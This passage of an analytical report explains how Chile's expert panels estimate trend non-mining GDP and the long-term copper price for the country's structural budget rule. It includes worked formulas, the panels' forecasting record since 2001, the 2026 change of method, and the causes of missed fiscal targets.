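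Responsibility is also clear. In March 2026 the Treasury minister Livermore answered a parliamentary question about the accuracy of the forecasts by saying that the OBR was responsible for them and had to explain its errors every year (Livermore 2026, *Office for Budget Responsibility*). The public therefore knows whom to question, though ministers can also blame the OBR. The OBR largely reviews its own work. When some analysts argued that it had underestimated how much the spending cuts announced in 2010 would reduce output, the OBR examined the claim in several reports between 2012 and 2017 and found limited evidence for it.

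The main objection is that one judgement by three people can change the whole limit. In 2011 such a judgement changed the adjusted balance by about 2% of GDP, and in 2025 a 0.3-point change in one growth rate was worth roughly £20 billion a year. If the committee is wrong, no other estimate in the rule offsets the error. A rule that pooled many experts' estimates, as Chile's does, would depend less on any one of them, though it would not correct a mistake most of them shared.

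A single office can also be slow to revise its estimates. The OBR's productivity forecasts stayed too high for years at a time, and when it lowered them, the government had to deal with the accumulated error in one budget. An average of many forecasts might have fallen earlier and in smaller steps, but only if the forecasters had revised theirs at different times.

A larger margin would protect against some of these errors without changing who makes the estimate. The OBR calculates that the government would need a forecast surplus of about £25 billion for a 60% chance of meeting its mandate, and about £50 billion for a 70% chance. The mandate requires only that the central forecast show a surplus, and in October 2026 the government accepted a forecast surplus of £15 billion.

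## How Chile's expert panels supply the trend values in its budget rule

Each year Chile's finance ministry collects forecasts from two expert panels, one for GDP and one for copper, and combines them by a published formula into the trend values used in its budget rule. It consulted about 45 experts for the 2027 budget, while Britain relies on three people to judge the normal level of its economy. Copper has its own panel because the government earns a great deal from the state copper company, Codelco, and from taxes on private mines, and this income rises and falls with the world copper price.

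The current procedure comes from Decree 203 of July 2026, the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Aprueba metodología, procedimiento y publicación del cálculo del Balance Estructural* (2026). It replaced a 2023 version and already applies to the 2026 budget year.

### From revenue to a spending limit

Chile's structural balance is the balance the central government would have if the economy outside mining were at its trend level and copper sold at its long-term price. A separate adjustment deals with lithium. European governments also adjust spending on unemployment, but Chile adjusts only revenue. For taxes, health contributions and copper income, the formula is

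structural revenue = actual revenue × (trend value / actual value)^elasticity

The trend value is trend non-mining GDP or the long-term copper price, which the decree calls the reference price. The elasticity measures how strongly each kind of revenue responds. It is 1.04 for indirect taxes such as VAT, 1.63 for taxes that people and firms declare annually, and 2.39 for firms' monthly advance payments. If trend output is 1% above actual output, 1,000 pesos of VAT count as about 1,010, and 1,000 pesos of advance payments as about 1,024. Annual taxes depend on the previous year's income, so the formula uses the previous year's output gap for them.

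The budget office, Dipres, which belongs to the finance ministry, adds up the adjusted revenue and whatever needs no adjustment. The spending limit then follows from the government's target:

maximum spending = structural revenue − target for the structural balance

If structural revenue is 22% of GDP and the target is −1%, the government may spend 23% of GDP. The limit stays at 23% when actual revenue changes, so the government saves the difference if a boom lifts revenue to 24% and borrows if a slump cuts it to 20%. For the 2026 budget, the previous government used a target of −1.1% of GDP and the panels' figures to calculate spending of 82.6 trillion pesos, according to Dipres' *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2025).

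### A copper example

Suppose copper sells for 440 US cents a pound on the London Metal Exchange, the reference price is 400 cents, and Codelco pays the government 1,000 from its copper sales. The decree sets the elasticity for these payments at 1.46.

1. The reference price divided by the market price is 400 / 440 = 0.909.
2. Raising this to the power of 1.46 gives 0.870.
3. Structural revenue is 1,000 × 0.870 = 870. The other 130 counts as the product of a high copper price, and the government may not base its spending on it.

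If the panel had settled on 420 cents instead, the ratio would be 0.955, the result of the second step would be 0.934, and about 934 would count as structural. The government would be allowed to spend 64 more, although the market price and Codelco's payment would be unchanged. A 5% difference in the estimate would change structural revenue by more than 7%.

The elasticity is above 1 because a mining company's profits usually change by a larger percentage than the price of its copper. The elasticity for taxes on the large private mines is lower, at 1.17, so 1,000 in those taxes would count as 894 with a reference price of 400 cents.

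When the market price is below the reference price, the adjustment instead raises structural revenue above actual revenue, and the government is allowed to spend money it has not received. That could happen in 2027. Cochilco, the state copper commission, forecasts an average price of 510 cents for that year in its *Informe de Tendencias del Mercado del Cobre* (2026), and the reference price is 537. If both figures hold, each 1,000 from Codelco will count as about 1,078.

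### Who sits on the panels

Anyone with suitable qualifications, including foreigners who live abroad, can join a public register of experts at any time. The decree requires a degree in engineering, economics, finance or a related field, and seven years of relevant work, or four years with a master's degree and one with a doctorate.

The finance minister appoints the panels. When the ministry needs new members, it asks Chile's fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, for a list of candidates, which the minister uses to bring each panel up to at least 20 people. Members serve without pay for up to six years in a row and can return after a two-year break. The minister can replace a member earlier, but has to give a reason and ask for the council's opinion first.

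One permitted reason is a record of large forecasting errors. This is a sensible test for the GDP panel, whose members mostly forecast the next few quarters. It suits the copper panel less well, because its members forecast a ten-year average, and a member's six years end before anyone can compare the whole forecast with actual prices. The ministry could judge the first few years of each forecast, but that would favour people who are good at predicting next year's price, which is a different skill.

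The decree excludes ministers, members of Congress, mayors and nearly everyone else who works for the state or a state company, except employees of state universities. It also excludes people with serious criminal convictions and people in bankruptcy proceedings. An employee of Codelco therefore cannot take part, but an analyst at a private mining company or consultancy can. *Budget 2026* (Alonso, 2025) names Juan Cristóbal Ciudad of the mining consultancy Plusmining as a new member of the 2025 copper panel, and he served again in 2026. The conflict of interest for such analysts is probably small, because the reference price affects how much the government may spend, not how much tax a mine pays.

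Turnover is high. About half the members of each panel were new in 2025, and another 15 people joined the two panels in 2026, as Diario Financiero's *Los nuevos 15 nombres que se suman a los comités* (2026) reported. New members make it harder for a panel to develop a shared habit of optimism, but they also have less experience of the process. Four names appear on both lists for the 2027 budget, so the panels are not completely separate.

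At least 15 members of each panel must submit forecasts. If fewer do, the ministry must hold a second round, whose result is final. Members forecast in a personal capacity, so a bank economist's forecast does not commit the bank.

### How 24 copper forecasts became one price

The copper panel for the 2027 budget met on 23 July 2026, and its members had until 24 August to submit their forecasts. Dipres had invited 25 people, and 24 took part. Each of them predicted the average copper price for every year from 2027 to 2036, in 2027 US cents, and explained their reasoning. Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del Precio de Referencia del Cobre 2026* (2026) lists all 240 figures.

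Dipres first averaged each expert's ten annual prices. These averages ran from 415 to 631 cents a pound, with half between 498 and 571. Dipres then dropped the highest and lowest, took the mean of the other 22 and rounded it to 537 cents, or US$5.37.

A plain average of all 24 answers would have been 536 cents, so dropping the extremes made almost no difference this time. Trimming is more useful as protection against one careless or dishonest answer. If the lowest expert had entered 100 cents instead of 415, the plain average would have fallen by 13 cents and the trimmed mean would not have moved. If an expert near the middle had entered an absurdly high price, the trimmed mean would have risen by only about 4.5 cents, because Dipres would have dropped that answer and counted the 631 it had excluded.

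Experts cited in Alonso (2026), *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz que le da un mayor espacio*, estimated that the increase from the previous reference price of 438 cents would add about US$2 billion to structural revenue, or roughly US$20 million for each cent. By this rough measure, a single expert's absurd answer could shift the spending limit by about US$90 million, and the difference between 498 and 571 cents is worth almost US$1.5 billion. Trimming deals with the absurd answer, but not with honest disagreement on that scale or an error that most of the panel shares.

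The published reasoning shows how differently the experts approached the question:

- The lowest forecast, 415 cents, came from a regression on copper stocks, world production, consumption and the exchange rate. It has the price falling from 510 cents in 2027 to 363 in 2028.
- Another expert took the average price that mining companies had assumed in technical reports on new projects in 2026, and arrived at 483 cents.
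- A third used prices of copper futures going back to 1959, in a model that returns to the historical average by construction. Its forecast falls from 646 cents in 2027 to 359 in 2036 and averages 484.
- A fourth expected strong demand from the energy transition and new technology, but deliberately let the price fall to slightly above its historical average because the longer-term risks were greater. This gave 460 cents.

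The last of these combines a forecast with a safety margin. The panel's task is to estimate the price, and the government can add caution by choosing a stricter target. If some experts build in their own margin and others don't, a government that wants a particular margin can't tell how much the reference price already includes.

Only the ten-year averages affect the result. Two experts averaged 520 and 522 cents, but one expected the price to fall from 601 to 514 cents over the decade, while the other expected it to rise from 465 to 644. Their forecasts therefore have nearly the same effect. That is reasonable for estimating a long-term price, but a government that relied on the rising forecast would spend for several years based on prices not yet reached.

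Dipres publishes the members' names separately from their forecasts, so readers can link each forecast to its reasoning but not to a person. An expert can therefore disagree with an employer, a client or the minister without anyone outside the process knowing. However, outsiders can't track who forecasts well over time. The published record numbers the copper experts from the lowest forecast to the highest, so the fifth expert in one year may be someone else in the next.

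### What the GDP experts forecast, and what the ministry makes of it

The copper experts estimate almost exactly the number that the rule needs. The GDP experts mostly don't. For the budget year, nobody asks them for trend GDP or the output gap. They forecast quantities that statisticians will later publish, and the ministry turns these into trend GDP in five steps:

1. Each expert forecasts non-mining output and the unemployment rate for every quarter to the end of the budget year, and inflation for one year more.
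2. For each quarter, the ministry drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.
3. It attaches these averages to the historical data.
4. It runs a multivariate filter of the kind the IMF uses.
5. It adds up the four quarters of the resulting trend, after putting the usual seasonal pattern back in.

In 2026 all 25 invited experts replied. Dipres' *Resultados del Comité Consultivo del PIB No Minero Tendencial 2026* (2026) puts trend growth at 2.6% for 2027, up from 2.3% for 2026. The individual forecasts differed a good deal. For unemployment in the last quarter of 2027, they ranged from 7.6% to 9.1%, with a trimmed mean of 8.3%.

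This arrangement has an advantage over asking people to estimate potential output directly. Everyone knows what an unemployment rate is, so the answers are comparable, and anyone can check them within two years. Experts who might disagree about how to define potential output only have to say what they expect to happen. The ministry also publishes the filter's code and the data, so an outside economist can repeat the calculation.

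The panel is independent, but the ministry supplies the equations and parameters of the single model that filters all twenty-five forecasts. If that model treats too much of a long boom as permanent, as the European Commission's did in Spain, improving the forecasts or averaging more of them won't correct the error.

The end-point problem also remains, because the output forecasts stop in the last quarter of the budget year, whereas the IMF's filter for Europe used five years of forecasts beyond the current year. But Chile's shorter horizon leaves less room for the over-optimistic long-range growth forecasts that distorted the European estimates.

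For the four years after the budget year, the experts estimate trend growth themselves, using a production function and assumptions from the ministry, which again takes a trimmed mean. For 2028 their estimates ranged from 1.4% to 3.0%, and the result was 2.2%. Trend growth therefore drops from 2.6% to 2.2% when the method changes, and the change in method may explain some of the drop. These later figures affect the government's medium-term plans but not the spending limit for 2027.

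The latest results of the two panels compare as follows:

| | Copper panel | GDP panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who replied | 24 | 25 |
| What they forecast | Copper price, 2027–2036 | Output, unemployment and inflation, then trend growth for 2028–2031 |
| Who combines the answers | Dipres | Finance ministry |
| Trend value for 2027 | 537 cents a pound | Growth of 2.6% in trend non-mining GDP |
| Longer-term result | The same 537 cents | Average growth of 2.3% in 2027–2031 |

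Panel members can't easily predict the results. A few days after the deadline, Alonso (2026), in *Expertos que integran el comité del PIB tendencial anticipan alza para 2027*, reported that economists on the GDP panel expected trend growth of 2.7% to 2.8% and that the expected copper price was above US$6. Both results were lower, and only four of the 24 copper experts had submitted an average above US$6.

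### Holding the trend values still

Dipres calculates the structural balance at least seven times for each budget year. The first calculation accompanies the budget bill, and the last comes out after the year ends, when the final data are available. Dipres updates its forecasts of revenue and output between calculations, but normally keeps using the panels' trend values from the original budget.

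Keeping the trend fixed during the year can spare the government from cutting spending in a recession. Suppose the budget assumes that actual and trend output will both be 100 and that VAT will bring in 1,000. Output then turns out to be 98, and VAT falls to about 979. With trend output still at 100, the formula scales VAT revenue back up to 1,000, so the government doesn't need to cut spending. If Chile instead lowered its trend mid-year by three-quarters of the shortfall, roughly what Fatás found in the euro area, trend output would drop to 98.5 and structural VAT revenue to about 984. The government would then have to cut spending or raise other revenue by about 1.6% of budgeted VAT revenue during a recession, because of an estimate that might later prove wrong.

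The fixed value also stops a government from counting unexpected growth as permanent during the year. USS (2026), an analysis from the Universidad San Sebastián, points out that if a planned reform speeds up growth, the actual balance improves but the structural balance gets worse, because output rises above a trend that has not yet caught up. The government has to persuade the next panel that the growth is permanent before it can spend the extra revenue.

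The protection lasts for only one budget. The following August, the experts make new forecasts using the new data, and the trend can change by whatever amount the filter produces.

The decree allows exceptions when the central bank revises the national accounts. If the bank raised its figures for non-mining GDP by 2% in every year and trend GDP stayed the same, the economy would appear to have entered a boom even though only the statistics had changed. The ministry therefore re-estimates the trend after each major revision. For smaller revisions, it does so once a year, at the final calculation. It must use the same filter and keep the experts' original forecasts for the periods without data, so it has no discretion over the result.

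After the final calculation, Dipres enters the structural balance in a record of compliance. That entry may be changed only to correct a factual or arithmetical error, not because of later data, new elasticities or a new method. If it is corrected, Dipres must publish its reasons. Dipres also keeps a second historical series, which it recalculates when the elasticities change.

Two series are better than one here. A government can act only on the estimates it has, so it would be unfair to use later estimates to declare that it broke the rule. But a compliance record based on the original estimates doesn't show whether they were accurate. Under the same system, Spain's structural surplus for 2007 would have stayed on the record as 2.4% of GDP, even though a later estimate of potential output suggests it was about 0.4%. Readers can check Chile's estimates in hindsight using the GDP panel's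 annual record, which includes a re-estimated trend and output gap for every year since 2002.

The ministry can reopen the estimates by calling an extraordinary consultation of one or both panels, but only if it has grounds to expect a substantial change in a trend value. It must tell the public whether it intends to change the current year's figures, and inform the fiscal council in advance. The council then has five working days to give an opinion on whether the reasons are good enough, and later gives a second opinion on how the new figures affect the projections.

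The council's opinion is not binding, so it can't block the consultation. That leaves room for a bias similar to the one in the EU's use of judgement, because a minister has much more reason to consult the experts again after the copper price has soared than after it has collapsed. A rule that required a consultation after any large move, up or down, would remove the minister's choice.

### Lithium, where an average replaces the experts

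Chile also earns money from lithium, mostly through contracts with Corfo, a state development agency. The decree has no panel for this revenue. Instead, Dipres sets a threshold equal to the revenue's average share of GDP over the past seven years. Only revenue up to that threshold counts as structural.

If the threshold is 0.3% of GDP and lithium brings in 0.8%, the government may base its spending on 0.3%, and the other 0.5% counts as temporary. If lithium brings in only 0.1%, the government may base its spending on only that amount. The copper formula would instead treat the shortfall as temporary and allow the government to borrow against a recovery. The decree describes the lithium treatment as conservative.

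Anyone with the published figures can calculate an average of past revenue, without appointing anyone or relying on a forecast that a minister could influence. But the average responds slowly. If lithium revenue has been 0.2% of GDP for years and then rises permanently to 0.9%, the threshold goes up by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the government has to wait seven years before it can base its spending on the full amount.

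A temporary boom raises the threshold in the same way, so a boom that lasted seven years would count entirely as structural while it continued. But because the formula never counts more than actual revenue, the government would lose that extra room to spend as soon as the money stopped coming in. It would then suddenly have to cut spending, which is the problem structural rules exist to avoid. That risk is the tradeoff for never letting the government spend lithium money it hasn't received.

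Treating copper the same way would do more harm, because copper revenue is larger and a rule that ignored every shortfall would force bigger cuts when the price fell. Experts can also respond to information that past revenue does not yet reflect, such as the closure of a large mine abroad. Whether the extra procedure is justified depends on how accurate their forecasts have been.

### What the minister still decides

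Each government chooses its own target for the structural balance, and the panels have no say in it. *Structural Balance Policy in Chile* (Rodríguez, Tokman and Vega, 2007) explains that the fiscal responsibility law of 2006 did not bind future governments to any particular target. The target for 2026 was a deficit of 1.1% of GDP when the previous government prepared the budget, and became a deficit of 2.6% under the government that took office in March 2026. *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta* (Alonso, 2026) reports that in October the finance ministry expected a structural deficit of 2.3%, which is smaller than the new target but more than twice the original one.

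The two targets are not fully comparable, because Decree 203 also changed how the formula treats Codelco's payments. In February Dipres had calculated that the old adjustment would lower the 2026 structural balance by 0.8% of GDP. Even so, the change of target shows that independent estimates can't prevent a government from spending more. Twenty-four experts can estimate the copper price honestly, and the government can still aim for a larger deficit. But it has to do so openly, which is better than adjusting an obscure estimate.

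The minister also sets the elasticities, after presenting them to the fiscal council, and Dipres must review them at least every four years. They matter about as much as the reference price. In the copper example, lowering the elasticity from 1.46 to 1 would raise structural revenue from 870 to 909, more than half the effect of adding 20 cents to the reference price. When the market price is below the reference price, a higher elasticity raises structural revenue and so loosens the limit. The council can object to a change in the elasticities or in the wider method, but the decree does not give it a veto.

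The panels also don't forecast revenue, the first number in the formula. According to the USS analysis, the ministry's latest projections cut the expected long-run revenue from a law against tax evasion from 1.46% of GDP to 0.5%. An error of almost 1% of GDP in expected tax receipts directly affects structural revenue, however carefully the experts have estimated the trend.

A government can limit spending growth even when the reference price rises. El Mostrador's *Más cobre, pero poco gasto* (2026) reported that the government would hold spending growth in 2027 to between 0% and 1%, although the reference price had risen to 537 cents. But Cooperativa's *CFA* (2026) reported that the fiscal council warned in October that estimated structural revenue would not be enough to pay for medium-term spending and meet the targets, while Dipres was counting on larger contributions from copper and lithium.

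## What Chile's panels prevented and what they did not

Chile introduced its structural rule in 2001 with a target surplus of 1% of GDP. The 2026 target is a deficit of 2.6%, and the government missed its targets for both 2024 and 2025. Outside experts have helped set the trend values for almost all of this period, so the record is a good test of how much such panels can achieve.

### Targets and results since 2001

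Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto (2020), in *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile*, describe how the system grew. The finance ministry adopted the rule by decree, appointed the GDP panel in 2001 and had added the copper panel by 2004. The fiscal responsibility law of 2006 required each new government to publish its fiscal plans and their effect on the structural balance. It also created two funds for saving surpluses. An advisory council with few tasks and no budget of its own followed in 2013. The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, which has its own budget and must report to Congress, replaced it in 2019.

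The table gives structural balances as a percentage of GDP. The recalculated results up to 2009 come from a committee that reviewed the rule in 2010–2011, and the recalculated result for 2025 uses the method adopted in 2026.

| Year | Target | Result, method of the time | Result, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | +1.0 | +0.6 to +1.0 | +0.8 to +1.1 |
| 2007 | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 2008 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
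| 2009 | 0.0, lowered from +0.5 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 2024 | −1.9 | −3.2 | – |
| 2025 | −1.1, as of February 2025 | −3.7 | −3.1 |

Chile's rule worked well in its first six years, but the country has run a structural deficit in most years since the financial crisis. Between 2011 and 2019, governments aimed for deficits of 1.0% to 1.8% of GDP. Gross public debt rose from 12.7% of GDP in 2013 to 25.6% in 2018 and 42.3% at the end of 2024.

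### Whether the panels explain Chile's early success

The economist Jeffrey Frankel made the best-known case for the panels. His *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) compared official forecasts of growth and budget balances with outcomes in 33 countries. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially in booms and for forecasts three years ahead. The bias was even worse among governments bound by Europe's Stability and Growth Pact. But Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even during a boom. Frankel attributed this to Chile's budget institutions, in which independent experts estimate the trend values.

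The finance ministry, not the panels, made the forecasts he tested. But the panels may still have influenced the ministry, because Chile's formula leaves it little to gain from an optimistic growth forecast. Such a forecast raises expected revenue, but the formula scales that revenue back to trend output, so the spending limit hardly changes. A minister who wants to spend more would have to raise the trend, which the experts' answers largely determine.

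This mechanism makes Frankel's explanation plausible, but there are at least two others. Chile was cautious before the rule existed. It ran an average surplus of 1.2% of GDP from 1990 to 2000 and cut its public debt from 37% of GDP in 1992 to 13% in 2000. It was also lucky, because copper prices rose unexpectedly from 2004 and brought in extra revenue. We can't tell from one country which of these mattered most.

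The result also didn't last. Fuentes and his co-authors found that from 2001 to 2019, official growth forecasts were too high by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. The panels were in place throughout, so they were not enough to keep the forecasts realistic.

There is better evidence that the rule as a whole changed how Chile handled copper money. Schmidt-Hebbel (2012), in *Fiscal Policy for Commodity Exporting Countries*, estimated how the budget balance responded to a temporary 10% rise in the copper price. It did not change in 1990–2000, but in 2001–2010 it improved by an average of 1% of GDP over five quarters, so the government was saving the windfall. Fuentes and colleagues found that revenue growth has varied almost four times as much as spending growth since 2001. Neither finding separates the panels' effect from that of the target or the savings funds, but without an independent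 estimate of the long-term copper price, a minister could have declared much of the boom permanent.

### How the copper panel followed the market

Fuentes and colleagues report that the copper panel underestimated future prices during the boom of 2004–2013 and overestimated them afterwards. They attribute this to the influence of past prices on the experts' forecasts. Schmidt-Hebbel had found the same tendency in both panels, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.77 between their forecasts and the current or previous year's price or growth rate.

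In a simplified example of how this habit affects a budget, copper has cost 100 for years, jumps to 300 for ten years, and then falls to 200. Each year the panel moves its reference price one-fifth of the way towards the previous year's market price.

1. In the first year of the boom, the reference price is still 100, and the government saves most of the windfall.
2. In the second year the reference price is 140, and in the fifth it is 218. The government still saves, but less each year, and its spending rises.
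3. By the tenth year the reference price is 273, so nearly all the copper revenue counts as structural.
4. In the eleventh year the market price falls to 200, but the reference price is 279. The government may now spend copper revenue that it has not received, even though copper still costs twice as much as before the boom.

Although the panel in this example is independent and honest throughout, its estimates make the government save too much at first if the higher price lasts, and allow it to spend too much once the boom ends.

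The experts should raise their estimate along with the market price when the rise is permanent, and some of the rise after 2004 did last. Schmidt-Hebbel found that the panel had raised its reference price substantially by 2010 but that its forecasts remained too low by about the same amount. The panel would have made larger errors if it had ignored the market entirely.

But the increases did loosen the rule during a boom. Government spending growth rose from 1.6% in 2003 to 17.8% in 2009, though the 2009 figure also includes a deliberate stimulus. Schmidt-Hebbel attributes the rise to higher copper price estimates and lower targets, which together outweighed a downward correction to trend GDP. *Corbo Commission's Report* (2011), a review of the rule in *Public Issues* from the Chilean think tank Libertad y Desarrollo, called the dependence of spending on the volatile and unpredictable copper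 price the main problem of Chilean fiscal policy.

### Trend growth that was too high for most of two decades

Errors in trend GDP were more consistent. Early estimates of trend growth for 2003–2006 were close to those economists made in 2019, but from 2007 the early estimates were always too high. Fuentes and colleagues calculated that the average error for 2003–2019 was 0.7 percentage points a year.

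They also compared the output gap that the government projected for the following year with later estimates. In every year from 2001 to 2019, the government expected output to be below trend. The projected gap averaged about −2.15%, while the later estimates average almost exactly zero. If the trend represents normal conditions, output cannot be below it every year for 19 years.

Chile's revenue outside mining is a little under a fifth of GDP and responds roughly one for one to output, so an error of 2.1 points in the output gap raises estimated structural revenue by about 0.4% of GDP. (In a typical EU country, with a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the same error would amount to more than 1% of GDP.) *Enhancing Chile's Fiscal Framework* (Larraín, Ricci and Schmidt-Hebbel, 2019) reports a similar figure, about 0.5% of GDP a year, from a conference held by the finance ministry and the IMF. Over 2003–2017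 this added about 8% of GDP to public debt.

Participants at the conference could not say whether the experts or the ministry was responsible. At that time the experts forecast the growth of labour, capital and productivity, and the ministry used their forecasts to calculate the level of trend GDP. The experts may have been too optimistic, or the ministry's formula may have distorted reasonable forecasts. Fuentes and his co-authors suggest that trend growth had been slowing unexpectedly since the late 1990s. Forecasts that relied heavily on past data and a single growth model were slow to reflect this.

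The same error is common elsewhere. *Output gap uncertainty and real-time monetary policy*, by Grigoli, Herman and colleagues, applied a statistical filter to IMF data for an average of 176 countries a year. The median output gap was −1.0% in the first estimate and −0.2% seven years later. IMF staff estimates for advanced economies, which no Chilean or European finance minister directly controls, showed at least as much bias. Like the record of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, this suggests that economists can overestimate potential output without political pressure.

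During the copper boom, the two panels' errors partly offset each other, because the copper price estimate was too low and the trend GDP estimate was too high. After the boom, both estimates were too high, which allowed more spending. Averaging the errors over the whole period would therefore make the estimates look more accurate than they were when debt was rising.

The GDP panel now works differently, so its earlier record is only a rough guide to the current method, which has not yet been used through a long boom or slump.

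### The crisis of 2009 and the Corbo committee

During the financial crisis, the finance minister, Andrés Velasco, lowered the target and changed how the ministry calculated the balance. From September 2008 the ministry adjusted the government's interest income for the cycle. From January 2009 it stopped counting temporary tax cuts as a loss of structural revenue. A year later it extended the cyclical adjustment to other income from property and operations.

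Under the old method, a government that temporarily cut taxes by 1% of GDP would have had to cut spending by the same amount to keep the structural balance unchanged. Under the new method, the tax cut lowered actual revenue but not structural revenue, so the government could make it without cutting spending. The official structural deficit for 2009 was 1.2% of GDP, but it would have been 2.9% without the changes in method.

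The ministry did this without touching the experts' estimates. It changed other parts of the formula, over which the panels had no influence.

The stimulus itself was easier to defend. Chile was in recession, and the rule had no escape clause that would have let the government suspend it openly and explain how it would return to compliance. But the new definitions made it hard to see how far the government had departed from the rule.

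In May 2010 the next government asked a committee chaired by the economist Vittorio Corbo (the Comité Asesor para el Diseño de una Política Fiscal de Balance Estructural) to review the rule, and the committee finished its final report in January 2011. Public Issues lists the main problems the committee found. Constant changes of method had damaged the rule's transparency and credibility, and the rule did too little to support the economy in a severe crisis. A sharp rise in the estimated copper price could also permit more spending than the economy could absorb without harmful effects, for example on the exchange rate.

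The committee wanted to keep both panels but give the copper experts better information. It proposed a permanent fiscal council and an escape clause with a plan to return to the target within three years. It also proposed that spending respond only partly to large changes in the trend values. Another proposal would have let a government loosen its target by around 0.5% of GDP in a slump.

Public Issues objected that loosening the target in this way would push spending up over time. It argued that governments tend to treat good news as permanent and bad news as temporary, so a rule that relies on distinguishing permanent changes from temporary ones will allow too much spending on average. The history of the copper price supports the objection, although a formula that tightened the target equally in booms would partly answer it.

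The government reversed the three changes of method in 2010, but the rest of the committee's advice took longer to adopt. BBVA Research's *Propuestas para una regla fiscal menos* (2018) described the advisory council of 2013 as an incomplete response to that advice. The law now includes an escape clause that allows a government to depart from its targets for up to two years after an extraordinary event such as a natural disaster.

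The idea of limiting large changes in the trend values made the least progress. Participants at the 2019 conference were still proposing it, and González (2021), in *Balance Estructural*, again named trend values that move with the cycle as a problem to fix. When the copper panel raised its reference price from 438 to 537 cents in 2026, the whole increase entered the formula for the 2027 budget. If the rule had allowed only half of the change in the first year, the reference price would have been about 488 cents. Experts estimated in 2026 that each cent was worth roughly US$20 million, so this limit would have held back about US$1 billion of spending.

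### Why Chile changed its method again in 2026

The latest change mainly concerned Codelco. Dipres' *Ajuste cíclico de los ingresos por cobre bruto* lists six limitations of the old adjustment, including its treatment of Codelco's taxes, dividends and lithium income, and its sensitivity to the gap between copper's market price and its reference price. In an accompanying note, Dipres estimated that each cent taken off the reference price had lowered both structural revenue and permitted spending by an average of US$34 million in 2001–2025.

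On 29 April 2026 the fiscal council published its Technical Report 7 on the adjustments for mining and other revenue. The council concluded that the method could make the structural balance too sensitive to technical assumptions and so less useful for guiding policy, as Diario Financiero's *CFA entrega recomendaciones para perfeccionar regla que rige el gasto* (2026) reported. The Ministerio de Hacienda's July decree cites the council's report and the experience of recent years. Its stated aims are simpler calculations, precision and transparency.

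Dipres had already used the council's proposals to recalculate the balance in its *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre 2026* (2026). The new method raised the calculated balance for 2025 from −3.7% to −3.1% of GDP and the projection for 2026 from −3.7% to −2.8%, according to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe semestral sobre el ejercicio de sus funciones y atribuciones* (2026).

As in 2009, a new method made the balance look better when the government was struggling to meet its target. The process was much better this time, because an independent body had recommended changes in advance and the public could see both sets of figures. But the new government also loosened the 2026 target from −1.1% to −2.6% of GDP at the same time, and the 1.5-point difference is easy to misread because the two targets use different methods. If the new method adds 0.9 points to the balance, the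 new target corresponds to about −3.5% under the old method, roughly 2.4 points below the previous target. Some of that difference may only remove the old method's overreaction to copper prices.

### Why Chile misses its targets

Chile missed its original targets in 13 of the 23 years from 2001 to 2023, according to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025). Measured against the targets as governments later revised them, the number falls to 8. Outside years of crisis or disaster, the average miss was 0.7% of GDP against the original targets and 0.25% against the revised ones. Governments often changed the target once they had trouble meeting it, and the council wants to allow this only when the escape clause applies.

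The miss in 2024 was 1.3% of GDP, with no crisis to explain it. The council's figures show how it came about:

1. The budget assumed structural revenue that turned out to be US$5,142 million too high, or 1.6% of GDP. Income tax receipts disappointed, and a fall in the lithium price cost another 0.4% of GDP in actual revenue.
2. The government cut spending by US$800 million, or about 0.25% of GDP. It cut investment by more than twice that amount, but day-to-day spending rose.
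3. The remaining US$4,342 million, or 1.3% of GDP, is the amount by which the government missed its target.

The panels forecast none of this revenue. Their errors are also unlikely to be recorded as misses, because Dipres normally keeps the original trend values when it judges compliance. An overestimate of trend GDP therefore makes both the budget and the final result look better than they should. Errors in trend GDP are probably additional to many of the recorded misses.

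Chilean governments have long been optimistic about tax revenue. The reforms of 2014–2015 were supposed to raise 3% of GDP and bring the structural balance to zero by 2018, but did neither. More recently, the government expected a law against tax evasion to raise 0.73% of GDP in 2026, but Dipres has since cut the estimate to 0.12%. The law's temporary measures, mainly a tax on capital held abroad, raised less than 14% of the expected amount.

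The formula largely cancels the effect of an optimistic growth forecast, but it cannot correct an optimistic estimate of what a new tax law will raise. Such an estimate increases expected revenue without changing output, so nearly all of the increase counts as structural. The government can then commit to permanent spending based on tax revenue that never arrives.

The Consejo Fiscal Autónomo traces two decades of fiscal deterioration to governments writing spending commitments into law on the basis of revenue estimates that proved too optimistic. Spending has also exceeded plans. In May 2026 Dipres projected spending for the year at 24.1% of GDP, 0.36 percentage points above the approved budget, mostly because of staff costs, health care and interest.

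The main causes differ in who controls them. The amounts below come from different years and cannot be added up.

| Cause | Who controls it | Example | Size, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend GDP too high | GDP panel and finance ministry | Yearly average, 2003–2017 | about 0.5 |
| Revenue forecast too high | Finance ministry and Dipres | Structural revenue, 2024 | 1.6 |
| Spending above the budget | Government and Congress | Projection for 2026 | 0.36 |
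| Looser target | Government | Published targets for 2026 | 1.5 |
| Looser definition | Finance ministry | Structural balance, 2009 | 1.7 |

Of the five causes of error, only the error in trend GDP involves a panel, and even there the ministry supplied the formula for the trend. The experts kept ministers who might have preferred higher trend values from raising them, which was especially valuable during the copper boom. But the experts did not make the values accurate, and they had no power over the other four causes, most of which were larger in these examples.

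The fiscal council covers more of the budget than the panels do, but it can only advise. It warned in three reports during 2024 that the government might miss that year's target, and the government missed it by a wide margin. The present government plans to reduce the structural deficit to 1.5% of GDP by 2030 (CNN Chile, *Hacienda fija trayectoria fiscal hasta 2030*, 2026). The finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, said that the plan relies partly on a recovery in economic growth (Cooperativa, *Quiroz admitió que el Gobierno no alcanzará equilibrio presupuestario*, 2026). That is risky because Chile's official growth forecasts have usually been too high.

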